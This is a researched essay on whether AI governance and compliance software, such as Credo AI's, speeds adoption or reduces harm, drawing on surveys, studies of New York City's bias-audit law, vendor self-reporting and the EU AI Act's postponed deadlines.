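Executives tend to agree with Shattuck. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) surveyed executives at 1,000 companies in early 2024 for *Responsible AI in the Global Context*. About 49% saw responsible AI as a tool for revenue growth, and only 13% said it was slowing innovation and time to market. The most common barrier to adopting generative AI was concern about harms (43%), followed by data and privacy (39%). Budgets were a barrier for 27%. If these concerns hold companies back, controls that reduce them could plausibly increase adoption.

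These answers are opinions, however, and the survey did not measure launch speed. It was run by researchers from Stanford and Accenture, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI. They included only companies with large revenues and focused on those that had identified AI risks or expected regulation. Executives may also see less of the delay than their staff do. Deng and colleagues found many studies in which leaders resisted responsible-AI work because it would cost money or postpone a launch.

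Later evidence is mixed. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (2026), a case study, found that unclear rules and fragmented governance were barriers to adopting generative AI. Staff disagreed about acceptable use. In one television pitch, colleagues could not find the location of a pictured house because AI had generated the image. Clearer rules might have helped the units work together, but the lack of them did not stop individual teams from choosing their own tools and running their own projects.

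AI adoption has also grown without mature governance. In her November 2023 post, Shattuck predicted that without confidence and trust, companies' adoption of AI would continue "at a snail's pace." In May 2026, *AI Growth Exposes Gaps in Governance and Readiness* (Underhill, 2026) reported research that found adoption was accelerating even though many organizations still had problems with governance and compliance. That September, *Companies' AI strategies don't account for their agentic tools* (Geller, 2026) reported a survey by EY, which also sells advice on AI, that found companies' governance plans lagged behind the technology they were using. Companies may have come to trust AI for reasons other than governance, or decided to proceed without much trust.

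Governance could still speed up adoption at the margin, but a correlation between the two would not prove it. Large companies can afford more of both AI and governance, and heavy use of AI may itself push a company to build a governance program. Reuel and colleagues found a similarly hard-to-interpret pattern, in which companies with more exposure to regulation had less mature responsible-AI practices. Those companies may have had harder problems to solve, and regulation probably did not make their practices worse.

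A better test would be to introduce governance in some business units before others, then compare how long projects took and how many went ahead. Such research is rare. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

Interview participants told Ali and colleagues that ethics reviews went better early in a product's design, when a team could still change direction. Teams often asked for help only after they had trained a model, and then had to scramble before launch. This supports Shattuck's advice to agree on requirements early. However, it shows only that early governance causes less delay than late governance, not that it is faster than having no governance.

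Selling governance as a way to speed up adoption also has a drawback. Many practitioners in the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed thought appeals to profit were more likely to produce surface-level compliance than real change. A manager who pays for governance to launch sooner has little reason to welcome a finding that the company should not launch. Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described a case where the right answer was not to use AI.

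## Does compliance software reduce harm or only produce paperwork?

The main worry about compliance software such as Credo AI's is that a company that buys it to speed up launches may end up with records of a careful process but make the same decisions as before. Critics of such software do not appear to have named Shattuck in print, but their objections apply to the approach she advocates.

### Obeying on paper

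The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not make clear what employers had to do to comply. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, set up grievance procedures and opened equal-opportunity offices. Some of these helped, but a company could have all of them without changing its hiring or pay. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman called them symbolic structures when they signaled compliance without achieving it. She argued that judges came to accept them as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, so that employers in effect helped decide what the law required of them.

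Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied this account to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy laws use broad terms, and Waldman argued that compliance staff and software vendors decide much of what those terms mean in practice. They tend to focus on risk to the company rather than to its users, and vendors build that narrower reading into their products. A company can complete every form the software generates and still collect more data than it should.

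A policy pack could work the same way. Where a law doesn't specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable, Credo AI or its customer has to pick a number. If regulators get used to seeing that number, it may become the standard without anyone having argued for it in public.

Shattuck wants companies to measure what a system does and act on the results, which distinguishes her approach from the policies Edelman studied. A grievance procedure can exist for years without anyone learning whether it works, but a demographic parity ratio measures outcomes, and a company that records a ratio of 0.75 has evidence that it may have a problem. This advantage depends on the company choosing a suitable measure and on somebody having a reason to act on a bad result.

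### What reviews of the tools found

*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), from the nonprofit research group World Privacy Forum, reviewed a limited set of AI governance tools, mainly ones that governments and multilateral bodies had published. It counted everything from questionnaires to software as a tool. More than 38% of the tools mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three fairness and explainability (how well people can understand a system's outputs) measures that earlier research had shown to be problematic for judging AI systems.

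VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* gives a sample size of 18 tools, so the share is probably seven of them. A guidance document that only mentions one of the measures counts the same as software that relies on it. The review is good evidence that official bodies had published tools without checking them well, but it doesn't give a failure rate for commercial products such as Credo AI's.

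Kaye and Dixon also found problematic measures in at least 12 entries in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. Credo AI's platform is also in the catalogue. Nothing suggests it is one of the 12, but buyers should not treat a listing as a sign of quality.

One common fault is using a measure from one setting in another. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) describes Audit-AI, a bias-testing tool whose definition of fairness comes from US employment guidance. Its documentation does not address whether that definition makes sense elsewhere. Shattuck's insistence on separate requirements for each use case addresses this fault well, provided customers don't simply accept the defaults in a policy pack.

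Wong and colleagues were more interested in what toolkits leave out. In 2021 they found 57 candidates and closely studied 27, chosen for variety rather than to represent the whole field. Technology companies had helped produce 16 of these. Many of the toolkits described fairness as a social problem as well as a technical one, yet mostly supported technical work by individual engineers and data scientists. The toolkits told teams to consult affected communities but gave little guidance on how to find those people or what to do if they objected. One called for "power-aware" engagement but offered no way to achieve it.

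Credo AI does better on the first point, since it involves lawyers, managers and affected communities in the work. It has less to offer on power, because a platform can't protect an employee who insists on delaying the launch, even if it sends the failed test to the right manager.

### A law that required bias audits

New York City has tried to make companies test their systems. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. Mayuga (2025), the commissioner of the department that enforces the law, told a city committee that employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor must be independent, and the employer must post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates about the tool.

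The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, this is the same as the demographic parity ratio. For a tool that scores candidates, auditors calculate it from the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio.

Navrina Singh, Credo AI's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the company "takes this New York City law and codifies it." The software connects to a customer's systems and collects figures such as the demographic parity ratio. This could save an employer time, but the employer would still need an independent auditor.

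Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024) reported in *Null Compliance* how employers were responding. They had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. Most of these employers had hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers verified the students' findings and gave employers a chance to correct them. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

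The study can't show that the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool doesn't "substantially" assist its decisions. It might also have emailed its notices, or paid for an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a company is disobeying a law or isn't subject to it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

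The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the rule-of-thumb threshold in US employment guidance. But in a companion study, people who worked in auditing said that many, and possibly most, tools on the market would fall below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Such clients may have been acting rationally. The highest penalty for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit could cost far more. A published ratio of 0.6 might help someone bring such a suit. A company that expects a bad number therefore has a reason not to measure its outcomes, which weakens the reply that measuring outcomes prevents symbolic compliance.

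### What the audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an audit contains many ratios and is counted here if even one is below 0.8. The larger collection also included audits that vendors had posted themselves.

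The more serious problem was that in 83% of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Such gaps can change the impact ratio. Suppose a tool selected 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women and half of the men. The women's impact ratio is 45% divided by 50%, or 0.9. Now suppose another 50 applicants did not give their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected all 50, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected all 50, the ratio would be about 1.27.

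Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. Even 28% is too high to treat a ratio of 0.9 as proof that a tool is fair.

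Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The law allows test data when an employer has too little historical data, and at least one audit generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. One audit that relied entirely on test data showed every result as green on a color-coded dashboard. Credo AI recommends a similar dashboard for internal reviewers, who would need to know what data the colors were based on.

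The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore post an audit that contains little or none of its own data, even though employers set different cutoff scores, which affect who gets through. This supports Shattuck's argument for governing the use case, because the audits often tested a tool in general, and any discrimination would have happened in a particular company's use of it.

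### How much of this is the software's fault?

Enforcement made these weaknesses worse. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective." According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline about automated hiring tools, 75% never reached the department responsible for enforcement. That department had also failed to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. It has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate.

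Better software would have fixed only some of what went wrong.

| Problem | Main cause | Could software fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law covers them | The law | No, but it could record their reasons |
| No minimum impact ratio | The law | No, though a company could set its own |
| Officials miss likely violations | Enforcement | Partly, if employers filed audits in a standard format |
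| Errors and missing details in reports | Auditors and loose rules | Mostly |
| Unknown race or sex of applicants | Data collection | No, but it could show how much is missing |
| Employers hide bad results | Incentives | No |

Software has most to offer in catching errors. Some audits reported selection rates that did not match their own counts of applicants. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of the tool's first use in 86% of audits, though the law requires employers to disclose it. A simple program could catch all three problems, but a program with a mistake in its formula would repeat that mistake for every customer.

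Compliance software also has to fill gaps in the rules. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that New York largely let auditors decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditing company Eticas built a tool to automate compliance with New York's law. The tool's developers, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, reported problems with the law's data requirements and impact ratios, among other things. A vendor can therefore implement the law correctly and still give its customers an incomplete test for bias.

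None of these studies compared employers that used compliance software with employers that did not, so the New York evidence can't show whether the software reduces discrimination. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced it either. They suggest the paperwork might help because, to produce an audit, an employer has to measure what its tool does and discuss whether it needs the tool at all. One employer told them it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Applicants gain from that change only if the human reviewers are less biased than the tool.

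### Who writes the report?

Shattuck's employer, Credo AI, sold what she recommended, and its marketing has since become more direct. In March 2026, it published a post called "AI Governance: The Ultimate Sales Accelerator." A commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and someone who builds these products will know things that an outside critic doesn't. The interest matters most when customers have to take a document on trust.

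AI Trust Reports, standard documents that help generative AI vendors answer buyers' questions, are the clearest case. In her announcement, Shattuck describes Credo AI as a provider of governance software "for vendors and enterprises alike," so it has customers on both sides of the sale. Credo AI had earlier written its own risk profiles of generative AI vendors. For the new reports, it supplied the template and helped vendors write the reports themselves. The announcement doesn't mention any independent check of the vendors' answers.

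There seems to be no study of how accurate these reports are. The closest evidence comes from a similar document, the AI FactSheet, which has 23 questions that a coalition of US state and local governments wrote for vendors. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analyzed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them. Vendors explained fairly well what their products were for. But 22 of the 39 FactSheets received the lowest score for information about training data, and 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure. Other vendors gave a number that nobody could check, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing."

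The interviews help explain this. Buyers wanted evidence about quality and risk, while many vendors saw the FactSheet as a chance to advertise. One hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Vendors also worried about revealing sensitive information in a public document. An AI Trust Report that goes only to a prospective customer might therefore contain more detail, but fewer people could notice a false claim.

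Kuehnert and colleagues still think FactSheets are useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process," the buyer can ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the system. An AI Trust Report is probably also best used this way, as a list of claims to investigate rather than as proof.

In 2023, Credo AI acknowledged the limits of self-assessment by advising Connecticut that companies should either publish their AI impact assessments or have them externally audited. This advice goes further than Shattuck's writing about internal process and would expose Credo AI's own customers to more scrutiny, so it is some evidence against the most cynical reading of the company's motives. But Credo AI could also profit from external audits, because it organizes the evidence for them.

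New York, however, required both an external audit and a public summary, and the results were still poor. Outside auditors also need a reason to be honest. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment with factories in India by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The experimenters assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Pollution is easier to measure than fairness, but the experiment suggests adding to Credo AI's advice that companies should not choose or pay their own auditors, and that somebody should check the auditors' work.

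### When the deadline moves

Compliance software is easiest to sell when a legal deadline is close, and the EU has postponed one of the biggest. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July delays them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as employment and essential services, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in the safety components of regulated products. DLA Piper stresses that the Act's basic structure remains in place.

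Credo AI advises providers not to defer governance work. In *What the EU AI Omnibus Makes Clear About AI Governance*, written for the company shortly before the amendment's final adoption, Rovilos (2026) argues that the law leaves many decisions to providers, including how to classify a system and what counts as a reasonable safeguard, and that an authority will eventually ask for the evidence behind those decisions.

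This is convincing for some of the work. A bank that monitors approval rates can catch a problem that harms applicants now, and laws against discrimination still apply even though the AI Act's deadline has been postponed. It is less convincing for documents whose only purpose is to satisfy the Act. The deadline was postponed partly because the technical standards were late, so a company that prepares those documents early may have to redo them. A company deciding what to postpone could ask whether it would want the result of each check even if no regulator requested it.

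The same amendment may improve some of the checks. It gives companies that use AI systems, as well as those that supply them, a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The conditions are strict, including that the processing is necessary and that the company later deletes the data. Missing information about race and sex undermined most of New York's audits, so this change could matter more to applicants than another reporting template.

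Until the new duties begin, though, companies will have more freedom to choose their own standards. In a November 2026 interview with the civil society alliance CIVICUS, Caio Machado, a researcher at Harvard and The Future Society, criticized OpenAI's promise to change when it reports dangerous users to the police. He said the company could change its threshold again and that the promise gave no independent body the power to review its decisions. The same is true of a threshold in compliance software. If a bank's ratio of 0.75 fails its own threshold of 0.8, the bank can lower the threshold to 0.7, and the dashboard will show a pass.
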